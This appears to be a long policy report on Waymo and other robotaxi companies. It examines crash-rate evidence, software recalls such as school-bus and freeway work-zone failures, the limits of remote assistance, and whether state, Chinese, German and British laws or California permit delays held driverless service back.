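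The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so its figures do not show how many of these a more predictable car could have avoided. The question matters in California, where companies must now report sudden braking by test cars on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more.

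Outside researchers have reached a similar result by a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

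IIHS could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. Waymo's good record is therefore not evidence about other companies' cars. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the results showed that the cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

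Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes per version to compare. Waymo is right about the statistics, but Reimer's objection still holds, because a bad update last month could go unnoticed in a good average over several years.

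Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's easiest test. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes fast rural roads and freeways. According to the California State Assembly briefing, two deaths have been reported to NHTSA since 2021 across all companies developing automated cars. Severe injuries and deaths come from similar crashes, so the drop in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, but nobody has shown this yet.

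### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or blocking a street for an hour. Evidence about these failures comes from complaints, federal investigations and recalls. In a recall of driverless cars, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and then changes the software, or restricts where the cars go until it has a fix. The cars seldom have to go to a garage. Because they share their software, one recall can cover nearly the whole fleet.

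American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes drove past such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which contains Waymo's account, covers software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5. The dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. Waymo reported no collisions and said the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as the cars passed.

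The new software did not end the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The absence of a collision is weak evidence of safety, because cars very rarely hit children getting off a bus. A fleet could break this rule for years before the danger appeared in its injury statistics.

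In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. According to the California State Assembly, they eventually completed their trips and returned to the depot, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly favours driverless cars, considers the reports overstated. He says the cars recognised the outage and treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, as California law requires, and that the company had procedures for requesting extra checks. Waymo then suspended service to avoid slowing traffic. He concedes that some cars stopped and that they were too cautious.

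He has a point about injuries, since a car waiting at a dark intersection is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the blackout showed that cars with the same software can all get stuck for the same reason on the same evening, when emergency crews may need the streets. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently, and an average over millions of miles does not capture this difference.

Nobody can say whether such stops are becoming rarer. Before the 2026 rules required companies to report immobilizations, the DMV learned of them only from social media and the news. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state not to let Waymo expand throughout the city, and described driverless cars blocking lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the public had reported only a fraction of the cases, because most happened late at night.

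Neither Waymo's crash rate nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow because, as Waymo notes, the cities in its safety data get no appreciable amount. Waymo didn't admit its first public riders in Denver, which does get snow, until September 2026, after that data ends. A regulator in Boston or Minneapolis therefore can't use the 82 percent figure to judge how the cars would perform in winter.

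Waymo has had to recall cars because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. A letter from NHTSA (2026) to the company put the number of affected cars at 3,791. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo was still developing a remedy when it reported the defect on May 1, and it limited the cars' operations in the meantime, according to the recall entry, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026).

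The longest run of failures on record involves closed freeway lanes. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, an internal safety committee at Waymo began meeting on April 20, 2026, to review one event from April 11 and five others. The number of events grew to more than a dozen. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that cars had passed signs closing a ramp and driven into active work zones, and that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides nationwide in May. From June 16 it updated the software to detect and avoid these zones, according to the recall entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July.

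The cars then entered closed lanes again, in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5 three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On November 19, a week after California had barred its driverless cars from freeways, the company filed a recall that appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November it still had no software fix, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

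Waymo filed a second recall the same day, this one about police officers and others directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6, before filing.

The closed-lane counts can't be turned into a rate, because Waymo's safety data does not break out freeway mileage. The fleet also grew by about 16 percent between the June and November recalls, and cars that drive more will come across more closures. But the failures came back after a fix meant to prevent them, and if Waymo had been confident in its software, it would have had little reason to give up freeway rides in Phoenix because of a ruling in California, except perhaps to protect its reputation. For now, closed lanes are a reliability limit for Waymo, even though its cars do better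 than human drivers on the streets of the same cities.

The reason is probably that lane closures vary so much. Work crews close lanes with cones, barrels, trucks, signs or a line of patrol cars, often at night and in layouts that change from one shift to the next. Software that has learned to recognise some of these arrangements may still miss others, whereas a human driver can usually work out what the crew wants even from an unfamiliar one.

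### What remote assistance can and cannot do

Waymo's remote assistance staff could recognise a closed lane from a camera image. Waymo says their help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and an outside audit found that the programme followed industry best practices. But staff help only when the car sends them a question, so they cannot prevent failures in which it doesn't send one.

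Remote assistance works well when the software detects that something is unclear and the car can safely wait. If a delivery truck is blocking a narrow street, for example, the car stops while a person looks at the scene and suggests a way round, which delays the passenger by a minute.

Remote assistance cannot help when the danger lasts only a second or two. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. Remote staff could not have assessed the scene and braked in time. The problem is worse on freeways, where a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 950 feet during a ten-second exchange. The software also has to choose a safe speed before anything goes wrong. The Santa Monica street was busy with other children, a crossing guard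 and several double-parked cars, and an attentive driver might have slowed down because of them. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have both opened inquiries.

Remote staff also cannot help if the car does not request it. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, the car drives on without requesting help. This may be why the freeway incidents kept happening even though the company had staff on call. Adding more staff would not help, because the error is in the software's estimate of its own certainty. Engineers can make the cars request help more often, but some of those requests will be unnecessary, and each unnecessary stop on a fast road carries its own risk.

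A third difficulty arises when many cars need help at the same time. A few people can normally handle a large fleet's requests because they come in at different times. In a blackout, the requests come all at once, and if the mobile network fails too, some may not arrive. Someone may then have to travel to a stranded car and drive it away. A 2024 California law is meant to reduce the harm by requiring companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and to let responders move a car that is in their way.

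Waymo's crash figures reflect the combined performance of the cars and the people who help them. This makes them the right basis for judging whether the service is safe, but they don't show how much of the driving the software could do alone. The number of requests for help per mile would be a better measure of that. California has replaced disengagement reports with reports on stops that end with someone fetching or driving the car, but these leave out the questions that remote staff answer in time to avoid this.

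## Where the law was open and where it was strict

If legal barriers had been the main obstacle, driverless cars should have come first to the places with permissive laws. Texas passed such a law in 2017, by votes of 31 to 0 in its Senate and 137 to 1 in its House, but driverless taxis did not arrive there until more than five years later. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles* lets a car drive itself whether or not anyone is in it. The car needs ordinary registration and insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic law, and cities may not add rules of their own. Senator Kelly Hancock, who wrote the bill, told Texas Public Radio (2017) that other states had driven innovation out by regulating it.

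### Laws and launches

The table gives the month in which each law expressly allowed cars with nobody in them. It counts a launch as the point when a driverless robotaxi service opened to the public, even if riders had to wait for an invitation. Shuttles on short fixed routes do not count, nor do the driverless rides that Waymo gave selected testers near Phoenix from late 2019 under confidentiality agreements.

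| Place | Driverless cars expressly lawful | First public driverless rides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo) | 2 years 7 months |
| California, with permits | April 2018 | February 2022 (Cruise) | 3 years 10 months |
| Texas | September 2017 | About the start of 2023 (Cruise); March 2025 (Waymo) | Over 5 years; 7 years 6 months |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026 (Waymo) | 6 years 6 months |
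| Georgia | July 2017 | June 2025 (Waymo) | 8 years |
| Michigan | December 2016 | None by early November 2026 | Almost 10 years so far |
| Germany, in approved areas | July 2021 | None by October 2026 | Over 5 years so far |
| Britain, with permits | May 2026 | None by October 2026 | 5 months so far |

Some states had no ban on driverless cars to lift, so several of the legal dates are later than they might have been. In Arizona, Governor Doug Ducey signed an order on testing in 2015 and a second in March 2018, and the legislature put much of the second into statute in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The 2018 order allowed a car to operate "with, or without, a person present in the vehicle" (quoted in SlashGear's *Arizona drops human driver rule for self-driving cars*). But when Ducey signed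 it, Randazzo reported in the Arizona Republic that Waymo was already running cars there with nobody behind the wheel, so the order confirmed an existing practice.

Texas had no ban either. Google had been testing in Austin since 2015, according to Roads & Bridges' *Automated Vehicles* (2017), and that October, almost two years before the statute, it sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through the city's public streets in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Florida's law before 2019 already allowed the operator to be outside the car under certain conditions, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 311 Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The waits in these states would be longer if counted from the end of their last plausible legal obstacle.

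Michigan allowed driverless cars early, from December 9, 2016, but only a vehicle manufacturer could supply the cars for a public ride service. A technology company could qualify as a manufacturer if it had built automated cars in the United States that met federal standards, driven a million miles with test drivers and obtained $10 million of insurance, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017). Google had met the mileage requirement by then, which a start-up would not have done. Robohub complained that the bill defined two of its main terms by reference to each other, so nobody could be sure which services it covered.

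Even so, Michigan comes close to a direct test of the claim that companies were waiting for permission. According to the legislature's analysis, some people believed the automotive industry was waiting for the state to change its law. The state changed it, but Waymo did not begin driverless tests in downtown Detroit until October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). General Motors and Ford, which plainly counted as manufacturers, are headquartered in the area but never opened a driverless service there.

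The gaps are a poor way to rank the laws, however, because passing a law early makes the gap longer. If Georgia had waited until 2024 to pass the same statute, its gap would have been about a year, and Atlanta would probably have got its cars on the same day. The launch dates are more informative. The Phoenix suburbs came first, in 2020, and San Francisco second, in 2022. Most of the other open states got no driverless service until 2025 or 2026, whether their laws dated from 2017 or 2019. This suggests that companies' progress set the timing.

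### Strict places that got cars early

Lee (2025), in *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, describes California's permit rules as stricter than those of Texas or Florida but points out that they did not stop Waymo from serving San Francisco, Silicon Valley and Los Angeles. In August 2025 those three areas made up a large part of Waymo's business, and the rest was in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

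California's rules may have slowed driverless cars despite the state's success. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all had their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so their engineers could ride in a test car and change its software the same day. The city also has many well-off people who don't own a car. Companies may have accepted the permit requirements because of these advantages, and the same rules might have kept them out of a less attractive state altogether. With Arizona's law, California might have had its first service a year or two sooner.

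Uber is the one clear case of a company moving because of the rules. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state's testing permit. When the DMV revoked their registrations, Uber trucked the cars to Arizona. Korosec (2018) reports in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* that the governor, Doug Ducey, had been arguing for lighter regulation to attract technology companies and their well-paid jobs. So Californian rules did move testing to another state, as critics of regulation would expect. But the cars still had safety drivers, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without having opened a driverless service in either state. There is no sign that the move brought driverless service any closer.

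Chinese cities are strict in a different way. A company typically needs the city's permission to run a set number of cars, in a set district, at set hours, and must apply again when it wants more. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu, the Chinese internet company, the country's first permits to charge for rides in cars with no staff on board. Each city allowed five cars, in daylight, in an outlying district. By the middle of 2024 Baidu had more than 400 cars in Wuhan. Waymo then had several hundred in its whole network, and the public could not hail a driverless car in Texas, where no law limited the number.

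The time between legal permission and launch means little in such a system, because the city issues the permit for cars that are about to run. A government with a strict procedure may still want driverless cars. Chinese cities compete to host the industry, and an official who authorises five cars may hope to authorise five hundred later. The Chinese cases show that fleets can grow quickly under close control of their size when the authority wants the service and the cars work. They provide little evidence of how the same procedure would work under a hostile city council.

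### Germany and Britain

Germany amended its road traffic law in July 2021 to allow driverless cars in regular operation. A company needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the federal motor transport authority and approval of the operating area from the state or local authority. It must also have a technical supervisor, a person elsewhere who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. Kizilirmak (2026) writes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that Germany already permits robotaxis in principle.

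Five years after the law, the most advanced public service was a trial. In July 2026 Moia, a Volkswagen subsidiary, began offering free rides in Hamburg in self-driving vans with a safety operator on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). Only selected residents who had registered beforehand could book (APA, 2026, *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen*). The trial was due to have ended by now, but Moia and the city's transit operator are extending it (Radio Hamburg, *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*). A minibus that completed a test drive in Berlin in June might enter service from 2028, but Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* reports that hurdles remain before driverless vehicles become common in Germany.

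Moia's safety operators are hard to interpret because Germany requires a company without the vehicle permit to keep one in the car. They might reflect unfinished software or an unfinished application, whereas an American company that keeps a driver in the car in Texas does so by choice. Waymo's behaviour is a little more informative, because it had run a public driverless service since 2020. It announced its plans for Germany only in August 2026, and they began with mapping one city and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo was the company best placed to use the German law, but for five years it preferred other places. It may have expected approval to be slow, or it may have had enough to do at home.

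Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the Act's permit scheme for driverless passenger services did not open until May 15, 2026, ahead of the rest of the Act. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, started London's first self-driving taxi service on September 3, with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) gives a legal rather than technical reason for this, because Transport for London licensed the cars under the ordinary minicab rules, which require a driver who can intervene and remains responsible.

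The minicab rules explain why Wayve and Uber's cars could not run without a driver in September, but not why nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. The two companies chose the minicab route when the driverless one had been open for more than three months, and a reporter who took a ride described the driver's hands hovering over the wheel. A company whose car still needs a driver has good reason to choose the licence that requires one.

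Waymo's experience in London is stronger evidence that the law is the constraint. The company planned a passenger pilot there in April and commercial service in September, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). It needs one agency to list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in London, another to issue the permit, and Transport for London to consent. None of the three had done so by late August. Transport for London has six weeks to answer once it gets a formal request, but it had not published guidance on how it would decide, and its director of strategy said in July that she saw no rush.

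In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's road network, and wanted the city to have more power over permits. If Waymo's cars were ready for London by September, British law was holding them back that autumn. But a launch date announced a year ahead is weak evidence that they were ready, and Waymo itself had not planned to carry the public in London until the spring of 2026.

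### Other reasons to stay away

Companies with reliable driverless cars might still have kept them out of states with permissive laws because they had too little money, saw too few customers there, or preferred to stay near their engineers.

Michigan's winters show most clearly how reliability limits driverless cars. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test site for automated cars, calls the state's legal framework "very permissive", and Axios concludes that the bigger question in Detroit is whether Waymo can operate safely at scale in winter. In October 2025 Waymo said its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it was still working on snow (Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025)). A year later, both Waymo and Tesla were preparing to find out how their cars would handle Detroit's snow and ice, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle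 Michigan Winters?* (2026).

A company could in theory serve Detroit only from April to November, but it would still be paying for cars, depots and staff that earn nothing for a third of the year, so being unable to handle snow is also a cost problem. Snow cannot explain why Miami and Houston waited for driverless service.

Money mattered everywhere, and Argo AI is the best example. Ford and Volkswagen backed this Pittsburgh company with billions of dollars. In May 2022 it began carrying its own employees in Miami and Austin in some cars without safety drivers. Florida and Texas law allowed this and would also have allowed Argo to carry the public. Argo closed that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and explained that Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Ford shifted its spending to driver assistance,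 which it could sell sooner.

Argo had about 2,000 employees. If each cost $200,000 a year, the payroll alone came to about $400 million. Even if each robotaxi earned a healthy $40,000 a year above its running costs, Argo would have needed 10,000 of them to cover the payroll, more than twice as many as Waymo had in November 2026. Argo had only a handful of driverless cars, so a legal limit of several hundred would have made no difference to it.

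Argo's problems with cost and reliability are hard to separate. It needed new investors because its cars were still years from earning money, partly because driverless software was taking longer to finish than promised. More money would have given Argo time to improve the software, which would in turn have attracted more investment. Investors might also have feared future regulation, but Ford did not give that as a reason, even though blaming the government would have been less embarrassing than admitting that the business did not make financial sense.

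Argo's closure also affected Germany. Volkswagen had planned to start a driverless service in Hamburg in 2025 with vans that used Argo's software. When Argo shut, Volkswagen had to switch to another supplier, Mobileye. At least part of the delay in Hamburg therefore resulted from a financial decision made in Michigan.

The price of the car affects how soon a robotaxi service can become profitable. Baidu said in 2024 that its latest robotaxi cost about $28,000 to build, which helps to explain how it could expand in Wuhan while charging very low fares. Tesla hopes that using only cameras will make a large fleet affordable, whereas Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If a cheaper car still needs a safety driver, the driver's wages soon exceed the savings.

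Small markets are a less convincing explanation. Waymo began its public driverless service in Chandler, Tempe and Mesa, suburbs far smaller than Houston or Dallas. Waymo says that after it opened in Dallas in February 2026, it carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list in under six months. More than 100,000 people had registered their interest in Las Vegas before the service started there. Nobody can know how many Texans would have signed up in 2018, but the state plainly had enough people and traffic.

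San Francisco came early because the engineers were nearby, but that doesn't explain why Phoenix came first. Waymo ran its first service about 600 miles from its headquarters, in a place with wide streets, good weather and a friendly governor. The governor's attitude may well have tipped the choice between Phoenix and another sunny suburb. But it could not have made the cars work anywhere else, and for several years Waymo offered the public driverless rides only in the Phoenix area.

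Boston's city council is now among the most hostile to driverless cars in the country, but in 2016 it was not. The self-driving start-up nuTonomy tested there with safety drivers, and Matthew Wansley, its general counsel at the time, told Lee that everything worked well in those years and that he thought highly of both the city and the state. A decade of goodwill in Boston might have changed who had a driverless service in 2026, but in 2016 no company had a car ready to provide one.

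### A patchwork of laws

Critics of state regulation can reply that comparing states misses the main harm, because companies decide how much to invest by looking at the whole country. If half the country might stay closed, and the other half has different rules in every state, a company invests less, and New York's restrictions leave Texas with fewer driverless cars. Open states would then wait as long as strict ones, so the table could not show that regulation had caused the delay.

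By May 2021, 38 states had passed laws related to automated vehicles, and 23 of them had set requirements for operators, testing or the use of public roads. CSIS argued that year that carmakers achieve economies of scale only by building for national or international markets, and that fifty different sets of rules on design, testing and performance would make this impossible. Conflicting rules could also slow testing.

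The manufacturing part of the argument is weak because vehicle design is a federal matter, so Waymo can use the same models in Arizona, California and Florida. The work of applying for permits, writing reports, buying insurance and teaching the software local traffic law does vary by state, but a robotaxi company has to do much of that city by city anyway, along with mapping the streets and finding a depot. The patchwork of state laws would be a much bigger obstacle for a carmaker that wants to sell driverless cars to private owners, who will take them across state lines, though nobody has such a car to sell yet.

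The effect on investors is more plausible. New York alone is worth a great deal to a taxi company, so an investor who expects it to stay closed to driverless cars should pay less for a share. However, CSIS does not estimate how much investment was lost this way, and its count of laws does not separate those that encouraged driverless cars from those that restricted them. Such a count also includes the Texas statute, which supporters wanted because it would give developers certainty, according to the Texas House of Representatives.

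The European version of the argument also lacks a measurement. Duboz and colleagues, who work mainly for the European Commission, note that the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, but that national traffic law still decides whether an approved car may carry passengers. They think this fragmentation may hinder progress. Their forecasts to 2050 cannot test it. They use the Bass model, a standard way of predicting how a new product spreads:

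n(t) = pM + (q − p)N(t) − (q/M)N(t)²

Here n(t) is the number of new buyers in a year, N(t) the number who have already bought, and M the number who ever will. p stands for people who buy on their own initiative, and q for those who copy others. The researchers set p at 0.002 and adjusted q until the curve passed through deployment figures from earlier studies, then drew faster and slower versions after interviewing experts. The equation has no term for the law, so a five-year delay caused by national rules would enter only through the opinions of the people who made the forecasts. The researchers warn that such forecasts have tended to be too optimistic.

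A proper measurement would compare what companies spent, and where, before and after an unexpected change in the rules. The best opportunity would have been a national law overriding the states, but Congress has never passed one. The companies' conduct gives some indirect evidence. If the patchwork of state laws had been holding Waymo back, Waymo should have been running short of open states. By September 2026 it served 15 cities in eight states: Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Nevada, Tennessee and Texas. About half the states permit driverless cars, so Waymo was absent from roughly two in three of the states open to it. Investors also put $16 billion into the company in February 2026, despite the closed states.

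Waymo is the market leader, though, and Alphabet had the money to wait. A smaller company that needed outside funding in 2019 might have fared worse under the patchwork of state laws, and there is no record of investors who stayed away because of it. The argument is therefore unproven rather than refuted. It is weakest for the years when no company could run a driverless service even in the states that welcomed one, because a larger legal market would have done little for companies whose cars were not ready.

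### Where the cars went once they worked

In August 2025 Waymo had commercial services in five cities. By September 2026 it had added ten more: Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. The company had better software, more cars and more money, and it could finally use permissions that states had granted years before. The increase did not come from a great wave of legalisation. Florida's main law was seven years old, and Texas had become stricter, now requiring state authorization for commercial driverless service, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

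Waymo opened in San Diego, Denver and Tampa on the same day, September 1, 2026, so California's permit requirement made no visible difference to this expansion. But Waymo already held permits in California, which made adding a city there easier than starting from nothing.

But all ten cities are in states where driverless service was lawful. Waymo went to Tampa and Nashville rather than New York, Boston or Washington, which are larger or denser than most of the ten and have many people who take taxis. Andrew Miller, who writes about transport policy, said at an event reported by Harvard Law School that the problem is now political and no longer technical. That is probably right for a dry street in Washington, but it is premature for Boston in January, since Waymo has not yet shown that it can run a public service through a snowy winter.

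At the same event, Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, said that states regulate differently because their residents want different things. He said Arizonans put economic opportunity first and rely on liability, while Californians put safety first. If he is right, the two states differ in their voters, courts and roads as well as their laws, and a table comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the laws. This matters little for the years before 2020, when the outcome was the same nearly everywhere, but it matters more now that some cities have hundreds of driverless cars and others have none.

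A legal barrier in one city also has less effect on the national total while cars are scarce, because it mostly changes which cities get them. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026, or about 300 for each city it served. If New York had opened that month, its first cars would have come from the same production line that supplies Tampa and Denver, and some other city would have got fewer. Once Waymo or Tesla can build more cars than the open cities can use, each closed city will reduce the number on the road.

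## How long permits took, and whether they were used

Permit records are dated, so they can at least partly separate the time a company spent waiting for officials from the time it spent on its own work, which a comparison of states cannot do. The most complete set comes from California, which the R Street Institute singled out as a place where regulatory hurdles mattered more than technical ones.

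### Two approvals in California

California splits permit decisions between two agencies, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving Waymo's latest expansion in the state. The DMV judges road safety. A company applying for a deployment permit describes its operational design domain, and the DMV issues the permit if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. To expand into a new area, the company must submit an amended application and wait for the DMV's decision.

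The commission judges the passenger service. The company has to explain in a passenger safety plan how it will handle situations a driver would otherwise deal with, such as helping a blind passenger find the right car or responding to someone hostile outside it. The commissioners decide a company's first application to charge for driverless rides. The commission's staff review later changes, but may only check whether the plan meets requirements the commissioners have already set.

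The commission adopted its rules for charging fares in November 2020. Until then, companies could carry passengers in self-driving cars only for free, in a pilot programme that dated from 2018. This legal barrier to a paid service lasted for two and a half years after the DMV's rules for driverless cars took effect. It probably had little effect at the time, since no company offered the public driverless rides of any kind in California until February 2022. Waymo applied to charge for them in December 2022, two years after the commission had made it possible.

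### Waymo's four waits at the commission

The commission's letter has the dates of all four of Waymo's requests, and the waiting times follow from them.

| What Waymo wanted | DMV approval | Filed with the commission | Commission approval | Waymo's delay before filing | Commission's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | – | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | – | 241 days |
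| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 8 days | 42 days |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 9 days | 54 days |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 68 days | 198 days |

Waymo had a request pending for 535 of the 1,341 days between its first filing and the latest approval, or 40 percent. Only the first of the four waits kept it from charging for driverless rides anywhere in California. During the other three, which made up most of the 535 days, it kept selling rides in the areas where it already had approval.

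The table understates the delay in another respect, because it omits the time the DMV took to review each expansion. The commission records when the DMV approved an expansion but not when Waymo applied for it. Staff approvals could also be challenged. Opponents asked the commissioners to review the staff's March 2024 approval, and the commissioners upheld it on June 20, 111 days after it was issued.

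Decisions took six to eight weeks in 2024 and 2025, which is not long when the question is whether to allow service in a new city. The 198 days taken in 2026 are harder to defend. Public comments and Waymo's reply to them took up 40 of those days, and Waymo took 14 to answer a request for more information. For the remaining 144 days, the staff were responsible for the next step. They waited until May 1, 93 days after the filing, to ask how Waymo kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders during a major disruption. After the last comment period closed, they took 78 days to decide.

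The question about disruptions probably stems from the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System cited the blackout in a protest against the expansion, because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. So the cars' own failures may have lengthened the review. But the blackout was already public knowledge when Waymo filed in January, so the staff could have asked the question in February.

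The protests had little effect on the outcome. The transit system also wanted the commission to consider the harm to taxi drivers and to give cities a say, and its taxicab committee asked the commission to refuse outright. The staff replied that the commissioners had already settled those policy questions, and that road safety was the DMV's responsibility.

Waymo admitted its first riders in San Diego on September 1, 18 days after the commission's approval, so it was nearly ready when the approval came. But its cars there still had human supervisors in early July, more than seven months after the DMV had agreed to driverless operation. The commission can therefore have delayed San Diego by two months at most. The delay may have been much shorter, because Tampa and Denver, where the commission has no authority, opened on the same day. That comparison is weaker if Waymo timed all three openings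 to suit the slowest city.

The Ojai may have lost more time. The DMV had accepted it for driverless use in November 2025, but it could not carry paying passengers in California for another 266 days. Waymo was slow to file, which accounts for 68 of those days. If the company had Ojais ready in California that spring, the commission's delay kept them out of service there, although Waymo could have sent them to another state.

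### Twenty months without freeway rides

The approvals of early 2024 added Los Angeles and let Waymo's driverless cars use freeways at 65 miles per hour. The R Street Institute welcomed the freeway approval as a pleasant surprise in the same article in which it called regulation the main constraint.

The commission's staff took 42 days to approve freeway rides, but Waymo did not offer them to the public until November 2025, 20 months after the approval. Even if Waymo chose to wait for the commissioners to rule on the opponents' appeal, which they rejected in June 2024, it then took more than 16 months to start offering the rides to the public. Fast roads are hard for a car with nobody to take over, and the company evidently wanted more time to prepare.

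Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San José until May 2025, which made freeways leading there less useful to it and might explain some of the delay in offering freeway rides in the Bay Area. But passengers in Phoenix got freeway rides no earlier than Californians did, even though Waymo had carried the public there since 2020 under an order that contained no such permit process.

This is the clearest case in California of a company getting permission well before using it. During those 20 months, abolishing both agencies' powers over freeways would have added no freeway rides. But the case covers only freeways, the most demanding kind of road, so it doesn't show that Waymo was equally unready everywhere else it had to wait.

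### How many companies got through

In June 2026, 36 companies had permission to test in California with a driver, and six had received permission to test without one, according to the California State Assembly. Three had at some time received a deployment permit for driverless cars. The number of companies with permission to test with a driver had risen by five since early 2025, while the other two numbers had not changed.

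It is unclear how many companies still hold a deployment permit. The Assembly's staff wrote in one place that one or two did, and in another that only Waymo did. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) gave the number as three in February, which may include a company whose permit covers a Level 3 car. On any of these counts, only Waymo had approval for a large robotaxi fleet.

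As many as 58 companies once held the basic permit, and at least 22 of them no longer do. By the Assembly's account, the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it began authorizing the cars, so most of the other companies that left presumably ran out of money, merged or lost interest. Pony.ai got its permit back but then moved its work out of California.

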